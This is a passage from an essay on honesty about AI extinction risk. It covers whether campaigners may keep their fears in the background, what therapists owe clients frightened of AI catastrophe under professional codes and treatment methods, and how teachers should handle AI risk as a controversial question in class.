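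Some of the accused also denied hiding anything. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never concealed his views, and that he often said the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. Other critics said that plenty of people in the field thought good scaling policies, backed by a regulator, could bring the risk well below the 10% that Leahy and Alfour mentioned. Someone who thinks that and campaigns for scaling policies is saying what she believes. Leahy and Alfour appear to have mistaken at least some honest disagreement for concealment.

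### The case for moderation

Campaigners can have good reasons to keep their most alarming beliefs in the background. Officials and their staff hear far more proposals than they can study, so they judge them quickly, and partly by who is asking. If a group of amateurs proposes licensing AI developers but doesn't know how a bill gets through Congress, the staff may dismiss the whole idea as crankish. A better-prepared group that brings a similar plan six months later then has to overcome that impression. Talk of human extinction could do the same damage, including to allies who never mentioned it.

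Moderate campaigners can also point to laws. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened experts to advise on advanced AI. Senator Wiener then proposed a more modest bill, SB 53, which his office said would turn AI companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into legal requirements. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Campaigners who refused to support anything short of a halt would have contributed little to it.

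A law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies might attract allies who don't share the researcher's fear, such as trade unions, privacy groups and people who consider extinction a fantasy. If she opens every coalition meeting with her 15% forecast, support for the law will look like support for the forecast, and some of these allies will leave. She may also think it more respectful to argue from reasons that her listeners can assess for themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection to basing policy on experts' hunches supports this approach.

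Finally, some moderates don't want what the radicals want. A person who puts the risk at 25% may fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead. One critic of blunt campaigning compared the call to stop AI with the Iranian left's demand in the 1970s for an end to the Shah's regime, which did end, but not in the way they had hoped. Someone with this worry sincerely holds the moderate position, so it would be dishonest of her to call for AI to be stopped.

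### Whether blunt speech works better

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the moderates are wrong about tactics too. Stephen Schneider hoped that a scientist could be both honest and effective. Soares goes further and thinks that honesty on this subject is now more effective. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people notice when someone presses an issue she considers secondary, because her arguments don't quite make sense. He adds that laws against deepfakes won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually towards the real problem.

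A reader can weigh those arguments for herself. But his claim that frank talk gets a better reception is factual, and it rests mostly on his own experience. He describes a dinner where people worried about AI would only bring up terrorists who might use it. An elected official at the table replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes everybody out, possibly starting within three years.

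Soares has also reported how people reacted to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement, and one said there wasn't time. But few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote, none would do so in public.

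Soares's other main example is SB 1047. He had advised friends who worked on the bill to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to put strong measures in the law. They didn't, and the bill failed. One of the drafters concluded that his advice had been wrong, because even the weakened bill was slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a threat to competition, which he took as a sign that nobody had made them see what was at stake. He asked why people who really believed that everyone might die would propose annual reports.

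He admits that the episode fitted both theories, so it couldn't show which was right. He recalls saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he concedes that hindsight may have made his memory too favorable. His friend has since softened a little, but points out that blunt talk working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. AI had become much more capable in between, and that alone could explain why officials were more willing to listen.

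This evidence is anecdotal, and Soares mostly presents it that way. Five out of seven is impressive, but the sample is small, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. Officials who agree to dine with people worried about AI aren't typical. The members of Congress who praised the book only in private could equally support the moderates' case, since they evidently thought that speaking frankly would hurt them. Soares does show that a speaker can raise extinction with some senior people without losing their respect, which refutes the claim that raising it always ends the conversation.

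The moderates' evidence is no better. It also consists largely of stories, such as one about a policy worker in Washington who lost standing for speaking frankly about AI taking over. Someone who misleads the public for a good cause needs at least to be confident that it helps the cause, and evidence this weak doesn't entitle anyone in the dispute to much confidence.

The researcher can speak bluntly without sounding surer than she is. Soares doesn't want people to pretend something is obvious when they don't think it is, and he is happy for them to tell a senator, "you don't have to agree with me". He can honestly carry a banner with the title of his book on it because he believes it, but she couldn't, since she put the chance of extinction at 70% even on the pessimistic assumptions of her forum essay.

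### Reasons she accepts and reasons she rejects

A campaigner who chooses her arguments to suit her audience may still believe them. Suppose a researcher campaigning on AI risk mainly fears that people will lose control of AI. Biologists have also persuaded her that AI could help a terrorist make a deadly virus, which she considers a real but smaller danger. If she spends a whole speech on the virus because the audience finds it easier to believe, she is giving them a reason she accepts herself. They can judge it on its merits, and her having a bigger worry doesn't make it a worse reason.

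The same campaigner might work in a farming county where a company wants to build a data centre. She has looked into the water supply and concluded that the data centre would barely affect it. She still wants to stop the project because it would be used to train more powerful AI. If she tells the farmers that it will dry up their wells, she is lying, even though her fear of extinction is sincere. The farmers might then spend years fighting to protect water that was never at risk.

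An intermediate case is a campaigner who says, as one easily might without thinking, "I'm here because I'm worried about bioterrorism." The danger is real and her worry is sincere, but she is also claiming that this worry brought her there, which is false if she would have come anyway. She could instead say "Here's one good reason to support this law" or, if her coalition agreed on that reason, "Our coalition supports this law because of bioterrorism."

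She also must not overstate what the law will achieve. Suppose she thinks that compulsory safety tests would lower her estimate from 15% to 13%. She can call the law a useful step, but she can't say it will keep everyone safe. Much of Leahy and Alfour's anger was about this kind of overstatement. They thought that people who wanted a halt had praised scaling policies and so left the public believing that there was a safe way to carry on.

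If someone in the audience asks the moderate campaigner whether bioterrorism is what worries her most, she has to say no. As long as she is willing to give that answer, she hasn't deceived anyone by starting with the virus. But if she would dodge the question, or play down her real fear with a polite "some people have longer-term concerns", she is hiding her beliefs, not just choosing her arguments. It helps to prepare the honest answer in advance, because people caught off guard tend to say whatever causes least trouble.

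### Codes for campaigners, and what campaigners publish

Codes for professional persuaders mostly permit one-sidedness but forbid falsehood. The Public Relations Society of America expects its members to advocate for the people they represent, but also to be accurate, correct their mistakes promptly and reveal who is paying for a campaign. The TARES test (truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility), which two American scholars of media ethics proposed in 2001, goes further. Its authenticity principle also concerns the persuader's own sincerity, which is not required of a lawyer.

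The law is less consistent. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission lets charities campaign with emotional material if it is accurate and supported by evidence. But Britain's advertising code exempts advertisements that aim to influence voters in an election or referendum, and American regulators police false claims about consumer products much more readily than false claims about legislation. A campaign group that misstates the danger of AI, in either direction, will often face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

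The two sides of the AI debate have tended to break different rules. Critics accused SB 1047's opponents of getting the contents of a public document wrong, an error a careful press officer could have prevented by reading it. People who want a halt are more likely to state a forecast as fact. Soares and Yudkowsky, for example, write of the companies racing to build superintelligence, "If they get there, everyone dies". They believe it, so they satisfy the sincerity rule, but a reader who knows nothing else about the subject wouldn't realize how much lower most AI researchers put the risk.

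Some campaigners who want a halt have published standards for their own speech, and these concern sincerity more than accuracy. Leahy and Alfour's standard is "do not lie publicly about grave matters". It would forbid the researcher from hiding her 15% figure but wouldn't require her to mention anyone else's.

Soares and Yudkowsky have sometimes done more than such a rule requires. One endorsement on their book's website comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. He recommends taking the danger seriously, but begins by saying he is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". They kept that clause, which a publicist would normally have cut, and Soares told readers elsewhere how many people had declined to endorse the book.

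## What does a therapist owe a client frightened of AI catastrophe?

On Saturday the frightened man asked the researcher whether he would see his daughter grow up, and she told him, sincerely, that he very probably would. Her 15% estimate covers the rest of the century, so her figure for the dozen years until his daughter is an adult can't be higher and is probably much lower. But he may well have gone home thinking, wrongly, that she considered his fear groundless.

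She is also unusual among therapists, most of whom have no p(doom) or got theirs from the same headlines as their clients. A witness or a campaigner talks about AI to tell people something about it, whereas a therapist talks about it because a client raised it and wants help with his fear.

### What therapists heard in autumn 2026

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times for an article of 1 October that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that worries about AI had become a regular part of Thompson's working day, and that clients outside the technology industry had them too. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, had just coined the term "techistential dread" in the Deseret News. The therapy company Thriveworks reported in its *Survey* (2026) that one in four Americans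 feel anxious about AI.

None of this shows how many clients are afraid of dying. Thompson's "existential threat" could mean a threat to people's lives, or to their careers and sense of purpose. Wilkes's dread includes wondering whether a new technology will "increase opportunities or threaten human thriving", which covers almost any concern. A person who tells a pollster that AI makes her anxious may be thinking of the end of the world, her job or her children's homework.

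A therapist has to find out whether a client is afraid of losing a job or of everyone dying, because the two fears call for different help. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job can look at vacancies, retrain, work out how long her savings would last, and talk to people who have been laid off. A man who expects everyone to die has no similar steps to take, and he can't talk to anyone who has been through it. Many clients probably have both fears, and some may find it easier to mention the one about work.

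Clients who fear AI catastrophe can have trouble finding a therapist who understands their concern. On LessWrong, a user called Whestler described discussing AI doom for two sessions with a therapist who gave only "blank looks" and seemed not to know what to do. One commenter recommended finding a therapist from the AI safety community, to avoid having to explain the danger first. Another said that plenty of people with a high p(doom) are neither anxious nor depressed, and that a therapist might teach better habits of thought but was unlikely to be competent on the question of doom itself.

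### What the codes require

The American Counseling Association (2014) lists veracity among the basic principles in its code of ethics and defines it as "dealing truthfully with individuals with whom counselors come into professional contact", with no exception for comforting falsehoods.

The American Psychological Association (APA) is slightly more permissive about deception. Under the principle of integrity in its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists don't engage in "intentional misrepresentation of fact", but deception may sometimes be justifiable "to maximize benefits and minimize harm". A psychologist considering deception must think hard about whether it is necessary and what it might lead to, and must take responsibility for correcting any resulting mistrust or other harm.

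Those conditions suit an experiment, in which a psychologist misleads volunteers for an hour and then explains why, but they suit therapy badly. Suppose a psychologist told her client that AI could never kill anyone, to help him sleep. If she corrected this later, he would lose the comfort and some of his trust in her. If she never did, he would stay deceived. The principle is also only an ideal. It doesn't override the code's enforceable rules, and the APA can't punish anyone for falling short of it.

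Both associations have been rewriting their codes. The APA's December 2024 draft, also titled *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), has a principle of integrity that doesn't mention justifiable deception and describes psychologists as speaking with "honesty, transparency, and consistency". The draft drew thousands of comments, and the International Association of Applied Psychology expected another round of consultation, according to its ethics page. The task force was still presenting a draft in August 2026, according to the programme for APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, so the 2017 code had not yet been replaced.

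The American Counseling Association (ACA, 2026) planned to finish sooner, and promised a final revised code for the autumn of 2026. Its chief of professional practice, Lynn Linde, said in NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) that the ethical principles, which include veracity, "will not change".

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions* (2018) applied to its members until November 2026, when *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) replaced it. Under the 2018 framework, members promised to be trustworthy, to work within their competence and to be candid, which meant discussing the known risks of the work openly and telling clients promptly if something had gone wrong in it.

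### Candor about the treatment

The BACP's promise of candor was about therapy, as are the American rules on informed consent. Under the ACA code, counselors explain the purposes, techniques, limitations and risks of what they offer, along with their qualifications and relevant experience. When no generally recognised technique exists for a problem, the APA also requires psychologists to tell the client that the treatment is still developing and to explain the alternatives. None of these rules requires therapists to volunteer their opinions on matters outside therapy.

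A therapist seems to owe her client full candor about the treatment, but she has no general duty to volunteer her own forecast of what AI will do. The committee needed to know the researcher's estimate because it was deciding on a law partly on her advice, whereas the client isn't relying on his therapist for a forecast. If she offers one, he may give it far more weight than it deserves, because he trusts her and is frightened. The ACA also tells counselors to avoid imposing their own "values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors" on clients. A therapist who answers a client's question once is hardly imposing her beliefs, but she would be if she brought every session back to her own fears.

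To be fully candid about treatment, the therapist should tell her client that therapists have good methods for anxiety in general, but that nobody has much experience using them for fear of extinction by AI. If she has never treated anyone for it, she should tell him that too. She should also explain that therapy may help him sleep but won't make the world safer. Otherwise, when he starts to feel better, he may conclude that she has shown him there was nothing to fear.

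A diagnosis needs the same care, because it can imply a judgment about how likely the catastrophe is. The American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders describes generalized anxiety disorder as involving excessive worry, meaning worry out of proportion to how likely or how serious the feared event is. A therapist who gives a client this diagnosis purely because he expects an AI catastrophe has in effect told him that he overestimates the danger. She has firmer grounds if he also worries for hours about his boiler and his daughter's cough, and can't stop. She should be ready to explain her reasons, since counselors must help clients understand what a diagnosis implies. Under the ACA code he can also ask to read his file, and she can withhold parts of it only if there is compelling evidence that reading them would harm him. It would be unpleasant for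 him to find that her notes call his fear irrational when she had told him it was understandable.

A therapist has a duty not to mislead her client about her own forecast for AI, even if she never states it. Suppose she privately thinks that he is right, but spends six sessions helping him look for flaws in his reasons. Even if every question is fair, he will assume that she thinks he has made a mistake, since that is usually why people ask such questions. She should either tell him that she isn't trying to prove him wrong or choose another method.

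Informed consent lets a therapist withhold her views on AI without misleading her client. She can say in the first session, "I'm not going to give you my own predictions about AI unless you ask, and even then I might not." Her later silence doesn't suggest anything false, because the client expects it. Campaigners lack this advantage, since the crowd at a rally has to guess what the speaker is leaving out. Here the view that one standard of honesty applies to everybody explains most of what a therapist may do. She can leave out more than a witness because she has told her listener what to expect.

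### What a therapist can vouch for

Therapists in both American associations must practise within the limits of their training and experience. This rule applies to reassuring a client as much as to endorsing his fears, though people usually cite it to stop therapists from doing the latter. A therapist who tells him "it won't happen" or "you're right" is making a claim about machine learning, company behaviour and politics, subjects her degree didn't cover. Reassurance feels more professional only because it sounds like something a therapist would say.

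A therapist's rules on competence cover the services she provides. They may not cover small talk about AI in the corridor, but they do cover even a passing remark in a session if she makes it to reduce the client's anxiety, because that is the service she is providing.

A therapist can tell a client what experts think, provided she says where she got it. If he believes that every AI researcher expects to die, hearing the 5% median from the 2023 survey may help, as long as she adds that some specialists give much higher figures. She should also consider how he is likely to take the number, since 5% may relieve a client who had assumed 90% but horrify one who had always thought the experts were joking.

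A therapist can speak from her own knowledge about how repeated checking makes worry worse, how lack of sleep impairs judgment, and how people behave when they feel helpless. She can also help a client with decisions. Suppose he wants to cash in his pension because he thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe before he retires. She doesn't need an opinion about AI to point out that, on his own figure, he has a 70% chance of needing the money. If he tells her that there's no point in going on, she should ask him about suicide, whatever she thinks of his reasons.

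### What each technique asserts

Therapists treat anxiety with several well-established techniques, and these differ in how much they commit the therapist to a view of the danger.

Cognitive therapy commits a therapist to the most factual claims, because it involves helping clients check their predictions against evidence. A client who is afraid of flying may feel that his plane has a one in ten chance of crashing. His therapist can show him accident records showing that the chance is well below one in a million. When she does, she is justifiably telling him that his estimate was wrong.

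Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophe, so a therapist might instead ask the client to break his prediction into stages. Suppose he feels 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. She asks how likely it is that companies will build an AI capable of this, and he says 80%. He gives a 50% chance that they would lose control of it, a 50% chance that it would then turn on people, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. The product of these four numbers is 10%.

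The client may be relieved, but the exercise shows only that his two estimates contradict each other, not that the lower one is closer to the truth. Almost any estimate will shrink if someone splits the prediction into enough stages, because people seldom give a single stage more than 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The client may also have forgotten ways for things to go wrong that skip one of his stages. And a 10% chance that everyone will die is still frightening.

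The cognitive therapist Christine Padesky argued in a 1993 lecture that the best questions guide discovery, but that some therapists use questions to change clients' minds toward a conclusion they have already chosen. A therapist who doesn't know how serious AI risk is can honestly ask only questions that guide discovery. She has to be prepared for the client to think carefully and end up more worried.

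Cognitive therapy works better on the client's predictions about himself. He may believe that if he stops reading AI news for a week, he will miss something that could save his family, and he can test this by stopping. He may also believe that he would be unable to cope if he let himself picture the worst, and he can test that in the therapist's office. The therapist can help with both experiments whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

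In acceptance and commitment therapy, the client practises noticing a frightening thought as a thought, without trying to settle whether it is true. He says something like "I'm having the thought that we're all going to die" and then turns back to whatever he cares about. The therapist asserts almost nothing about AI. She does assert that he can live well while still afraid, which is a psychological claim she can support.

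Part of that support comes from people whose fears were realistic, though they were not afraid that everyone would die. In a small trial published in 2012, Rost and colleagues randomly assigned 47 women with advanced ovarian cancer to acceptance and commitment therapy or to the cognitive therapy their clinic usually provided. Mood and quality of life improved more in the acceptance and commitment group. APA's *Struggling with your career?* (2026) also links a treatment of this type to less distress among people with difficulties at work, so it may suit clients who fear losing their jobs.

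A client may still take some of the exercises as a judgment on his beliefs. Therapists sometimes ask a client to sing his worst thought to the tune of "Happy Birthday" so that the words affect him less. This can relieve someone whose thought is "I'm a failure", but a client who has carefully concluded that his daughter may not live to be thirty might reasonably take it as mockery. Whestler's experience suggests that something gentler can work. Whestler felt better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, although the underlying beliefs hadn't changed. This is one person's report, and a client who avoids the subject altogether may find it harder to face later.

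Therapists treating obsessive-compulsive disorder often refuse to give reassurance. A client might ask his wife thirty times a day whether AI is going to kill them. Each "no" calms him for a few minutes, then the doubt returns, and he learns that only another "no" will help. His therapist teaches him to leave the question unanswered until the urge to ask it fades. They may practise with a sentence such as "Maybe it will happen and maybe it won't", which is true as long as neither outcome is certain.

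A therapist can refuse to answer a frightened man and still be candid, if she has explained the refusal beforehand and he has agreed to it. He knows why she is silent and that she would be just as silent if she thought the risk was zero, so he can't infer her view of the risk from her silence. This works only if she declines every time he repeats the question. If she answers "no" on her optimistic days and declines on the others, he will soon notice. She also needs to be sure that he has the disorder. If someone asks once because he wants to know, she should treat it as an ordinary question.

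### Some "healthy alternatives"

Therapists also publish advice for people they will never meet, who can't ask them to clarify it. GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety*, by the psychologist Walter Matweychuk, lists four anxious thoughts about AI and gives a "healthy alternative" to each. Matweychuk practises rational emotive behavior therapy, a forerunner of cognitive therapy that targets rigid demands such as "this must not happen". The article is mostly about work, and none of its four pairs mentions extinction, though a reader searching for help with AI anxiety may be worried about it.

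The first alternative thought, "By mastering AI as a tool, I can flourish in an AI-driven economy," is an economic forecast. It will come true for some people, but nobody knows how many, and it depends on AI remaining a tool that somebody has to master. The second is that layoffs have happened before, which is true, and that the worried employee will become "the go-to person" in his organization, which can't be true of everybody who reads the article.

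In the third, the reader tells himself, "With psychological flexibility, I can adapt to whatever the future holds." This is fine as encouragement to someone who might have to change careers, but it is false as a statement about every possible future, because he can't adapt to a catastrophe that kills him. The fourth, about AI companions and human relationships, is the most careful. It suggests that "perhaps" people can have both, and recommends an open mind and some scepticism.

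Matweychuk makes bolder claims in the text around these thoughts, including that "most catastrophic AI fears are exaggerated and unprovable". Nobody can prove in advance either that a catastrophe will happen or that it won't. To call the fears exaggerated, Matweychuk would need some idea of the right level of fear, and the article offers no evidence about that. Matweychuk also writes that "the biggest risk is avoidance, not AI itself". That may be true for a bookkeeper who refuses to open a spreadsheet program with AI in it, but ranking the risks in general is well outside a psychologist's competence.

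The therapy doesn't depend on any of these claims. Albert Ellis, who invented it, preferred to have clients suppose that the worst would happen and then question their belief that they couldn't bear it. Matweychuk's own distinction between concern that leads people to prepare and anxiety that leads them to hide is useful and holds however dangerous AI turns out to be. An honest version of the third alternative might read, "I don't know what's coming. I've coped with hard things before, and I can decide what to do this week." It is less cheerful than the original, but a reader who fears extinction could believe it.

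### What doctors found out about bad news

A therapist who accepts all this may still feel that a flat "no, of course not" would do her client more good than the truth. Doctors once felt the same about cancer. In Donald Oken's 1961 survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Their main reason was clinical experience.

In 1977 Dennis Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital in Rochester, New York. They published the results in 1979 as *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*. Of the 264 doctors (38%) who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors who favoured openness may have been keener to reply, but that can't explain a reversal on this scale.

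The doctors of 1977 also gave clinical experience as their main reason. So experience had led two groups of doctors, sixteen years apart, to opposite policies. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction instead of properly designed studies. A therapist who says that in her experience clients can't cope with an honest answer about AI should bear this in mind, especially if she has never tried giving one.

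For *Hope and Prognostic Disclosure* (2007), Jennifer Mack and colleagues asked 194 parents whose children were in their first year of cancer treatment in Boston what the doctor had told them about the child's prospects and how often the doctor's way of talking made them feel hopeful. Parents who remembered hearing more about the prognosis were more likely to feel hopeful, including those whose children had a poor chance of a cure.

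Andrea Enzinger and colleagues reported similar findings in 2015 from 590 patients with advanced cancer that chemotherapy had failed to stop. While 71% wanted to know how long they were likely to live, under 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to estimate their life expectancy, the median guess was 12 months for those who remembered being told and 48 months for the rest. Most of these patients died within months. Those who remembered hearing a prognosis were no sadder or more anxious than the others, and their relationships with their doctors were no worse.

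Neither study was an experiment, so the results don't prove that frankness creates hope. Doctors may have spoken more openly to people who seemed able to handle it, and hopeful parents may remember conversations differently. The results still count against the old assumption that frankness destroys hope.

In a widely taught method for breaking bad news, the doctor first finds out how much the patient wants to know. A therapist can do the same by asking, "Do you want to know what I think, or do you want to tell me how bad it's been?" Some clients who ask about the end of the world want to talk about their distress.

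The comparison with medicine fails at an important point, because no expert can diagnose AI risk the way an oncologist diagnoses cancer. The doctors in Oken's survey had a pathologist's report, and they were hiding a fact about the patient's own body that he needed to choose treatment and put his affairs in order. A therapist who keeps her forecast to herself isn't hiding a diagnosis. She couldn't refer her client to someone who knew the prognosis, because AI researchers have no past cases to go by either. Medicine's experience therefore gives her a strong reason not to lie to her client for his own good, but much less reason to volunteer a probability of catastrophe.

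### What climate-aware therapists do

Therapists who treat distress about climate change have more experience with fears that a whole society shares. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for a 2021 paper in The Lancet Planetary Health, and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about the climate. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", so treating such fear as a disorder would mean diagnosing most of the young people surveyed.

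The Climate Psychology Alliance, a network that began in Britain, and therapists with similar views treat distress about the climate as a reasonable response to a real danger, and they don't hurry to talk clients out of it. They let people grieve, help them find others who feel the same way, and treat the symptoms that stop them from functioning. They also expect therapists to deal with their own feelings about the climate first, since a therapist who can't bear the subject will tend to avoid it. One of the people who answered Whestler claimed that the standard treatment for climate worry is to persuade the client to stop worrying, but climate-aware therapists reject that treatment.

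Much of their approach would suit a client afraid of AI, and it would have spared Whestler the blank looks, but the opening assurance needs changing. A therapist can tell a client that the climate is warming and that people are causing it, because thousands of scientists have established this, but she can't tell him with the same confidence that AI threatens his life. She can tell him that serious scientists share his worry and others don't, so he isn't mad to have it. That may be enough, because a client whose friends have laughed at him for months probably needs to know that he isn't ridiculous more than he needs a second opinion on the odds.

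Climate-aware therapists often encourage clients to act, but action doesn't reliably calm people. Maria Ojala studied 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds for a 2012 paper and found that those who coped with climate change by trying to do something about it tended to feel worse day to day. Children who also found meaning or trust in the situation, for instance by thinking about how many other people were working on it, felt better. A single survey of children can't show what caused what, but it is still a reason not to prescribe campaigning as a treatment. A therapist who belongs to a campaign has another reason, since a client who joined to please her would be acting on her beliefs instead of his own.

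### "Do you think we are going to die?"

Suppose the frightened man sees an ordinary therapist, Ruth, instead of the researcher. Ruth has read a few articles about AI and thinks the chance of catastrophe is perhaps 1%. Halfway through the second session he asks her, "Do you think we are going to die?"

"From AI?" Ruth says. "I don't expect it, no. I'm not a good person to ask, though. Some people know far more about it than I do and are a lot more frightened."

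A client frightened of AI catastrophe asks his therapist whether she thinks he is being ridiculous. She tells him that she isn't as worried as he is and could be wrong. She is sure, though, that he has slept four hours a night since September, and she has helped other people with that. She suggests they start with his sleep and his habit of checking the news at two in the morning, and points out that none of this depends on her being right about AI. Her answer is true and short enough for him to take in, whereas "Of course not" would have claimed a certainty that she lacks.

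If Ruth found his fear too silly to take seriously, she couldn't refer him to a colleague for that reason. Under the ACA code, counselors may not refer a client elsewhere solely because of their own beliefs, though they must if they lack the competence to help. She would have to learn enough about the subject to listen properly.

Suppose he asks Joan the same question. She thinks the chance is about 40%, and she has worried about it for two years without telling him. "No" would be close to a lie, even if she meant it kindly. "Yes" would misrepresent her estimate and give him a frightening prediction from someone with no authority on the subject. "I don't know" is accurate, but if she stops there, he may think she has never given it much thought.

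"I don't know," Joan says, "and it frightens me too, some days. I'd rather not put a number on it. I'd be guessing, and I think you'd treat my guess as if it came from somebody who knew."

He will correctly gather that her number isn't tiny. Some therapists never discuss their own opinions, and if Joan had explained in the first session that she was one of them, she could have declined to answer without giving much away. But if she had cheerfully told him last week that his flight to Spain wouldn't crash, he would learn nearly everything from a sudden rule against predictions.

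Then he asks why, in that case, they are bothering with his sleep. Joan says she can't tell him how many years there will be, but he has told her he wants to spend them with his daughter, and right now he is too tired to play with her. Joan can say this honestly while putting the risk at 40%, and Ruth could say it while putting the risk at 1%.

Joan has a further duty that Ruth doesn't. Counselors must watch for signs that their own emotional problems are affecting their work, and get help or step back if they are. Sharing a client's fear isn't an impairment in itself and may make her a better listener, but she should talk to her supervisor about it. If she notices she has begun looking forward to his sessions because he is the only person she can discuss it with, she should help him find another therapist and tell him why.

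## What does a teacher owe a class?

The sixteen-year-olds who hear the researcher on Thursday can't walk out, whereas the frightened man on Saturday chose to see a therapist and could stop going. She may also mark their work, so a pupil who thinks she is wrong about AI has a reason to keep quiet. Most of the class know too little about the field to notice what she leaves out.

The lesson also has a different purpose from a briefing to a committee, which only needs to know roughly how large the risk is. A pupil is at school partly to learn how to judge such claims for himself, so he has learned very little if he copies down "15%" and believes it, even if 15% is a good estimate. Teachers therefore often hold back true statements. For example, a maths teacher may refuse to read out the answers, and nobody accuses her of deceiving the class.

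### Which questions to teach as open

In 2008 Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, proposed the best-known rule for deciding which questions a teacher should leave open. He calls it the epistemic criterion, and he defended it again in *Revisited* (2026). Under this rule, a teacher should leave a question open when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". When the evidence settles a question, she should teach the answer and try to persuade the class of it. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) traces the quoted formula to an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden.

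Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, sets out and criticises Hand's two arguments for his rule. The first is that if a teacher stays neutral on something the evidence has settled, pupils may conclude that evidence doesn't decide what they should believe. The second is that if she persuades them of something the evidence leaves unsettled, she must have used something other than evidence. Tillson doubts both. Pupils usually assume that a teacher who withholds an answer wants them to work it out. A person can also believe something for good reasons that still leave other people free to disagree, so persuasion on an open question needn't involve trickery. Tillson nevertheless keeps Hand's rule for matters on which a false belief would do serious harm, and human extinction is surely one of them.

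A lesson on AI risk can easily slide between two claims that Hand's rule treats differently. "AI could cause human extinction" may mean only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. Even a sceptic such as Yann LeCun needn't dispute that, and a teacher can present it as settled. But most pupils will hear that the chance is large enough to plan for. Scientists disagree about that, so that question is open. The teacher can still present as fact that many prominent people in the field take the danger seriously. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive did too. An essay claiming that no serious person worries about extinction should therefore lose marks.

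"AI probably will cause extinction" is also open, though much less evenly balanced. The researcher can't teach it as true, since she doesn't believe it and most AI researchers put the chance far below 50%. She shouldn't teach it as false either, because the surveys only record opinions, and a pupil who has followed the pessimists' arguments and finds them convincing isn't being unreasonable. But he should know that he is in a minority. The researcher didn't make that clear when she told the class that some scientists are very worried and others think the worry is overblown, and a pupil could easily take her to mean that the field is evenly split.

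To judge the claim "AI development should stop", pupils also have to weigh things no forecast can settle, such as the medicines a halt might delay and whether other countries would join it. Two pupils could accept the 15% and still disagree about a halt without either being mistaken.

### Rival rules

Writing in the education magazine Kappan, the teacher educator Wayne Journell compares Hand's rule with its rivals. The weakest rival counts a question as open whenever people disagree about it, which would require science teachers to debate the shape of the Earth. There is plenty of this kind of disagreement about AI risk. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Jacob Coxon's warning that extinction is coming soon "absolutely preposterous". A teacher who wants to use that article should ask what evidence it gives, because the strength of an author's contempt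 is not evidence about the risk.

Under the political criterion, teachers should present as settled whatever follows from the shared values of a democratic society, and stay neutral on the rest. They would teach as settled that it would be terrible for everyone to die, but stay neutral on how much risk of that a country should accept in return for faster progress.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, two American education researchers, prefer the politically authentic criterion, which treats a question as open if it is on ballots or before legislatures. By that test, a ban on superintelligence clearly became an open question for the classroom in September 2026, when Axios reported Bernie Sanders's proposal for one. The criterion is useful for finding topics that matter to future voters, but politicians also argue about things that scientists have settled, such as climate change, which is Journell's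 example. He would accept a science teacher who presents human-caused warming as settled and a civics teacher who has pupils deliberate about it, since the civics pupils are learning how lawmakers weigh different kinds of evidence. A computer science teacher can't divide the work so neatly with a colleague, because her own field hasn't settled how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Anders and Shudak add a test of expert opinion, under which a question is controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree. People could argue about whether the relevant experts on extinction are AI researchers in general or the smaller group who specialise in AI safety. The distinction hardly matters for a teacher, because the members of each group disagree among themselves.

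All these rules tell a teacher how to handle a topic once she has raised it, but Tillson comes closer to saying when she must raise it. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and asks why nobody warned him, and his doctor replies, "you never asked". Tillson concludes that people who know something momentous have a duty to share it without waiting to be asked. He also wants expert consensus before a teacher presses a claim as true, so the duty can't cover the researcher's 15%, though it plausibly covers the fact that many experts think extinction is possible and worth preventing. A sixteen-year-old will soon vote and choose what to study, and a course on AI that covered cheating and deepfakes but never mentioned extinction would leave out something that might affect both decisions.

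### Whether to say what she thinks

Sooner or later a pupil will ask the researcher for her own opinion. In 1986 the American educator Thomas Kelly described four positions a teacher can take on controversial questions:

- Exclusive neutrality keeps such questions out of the classroom altogether.
- Exclusive partiality teaches one answer as correct and shuts out the others.
- Neutral impartiality gives every serious answer a fair hearing while the teacher keeps her own to herself.
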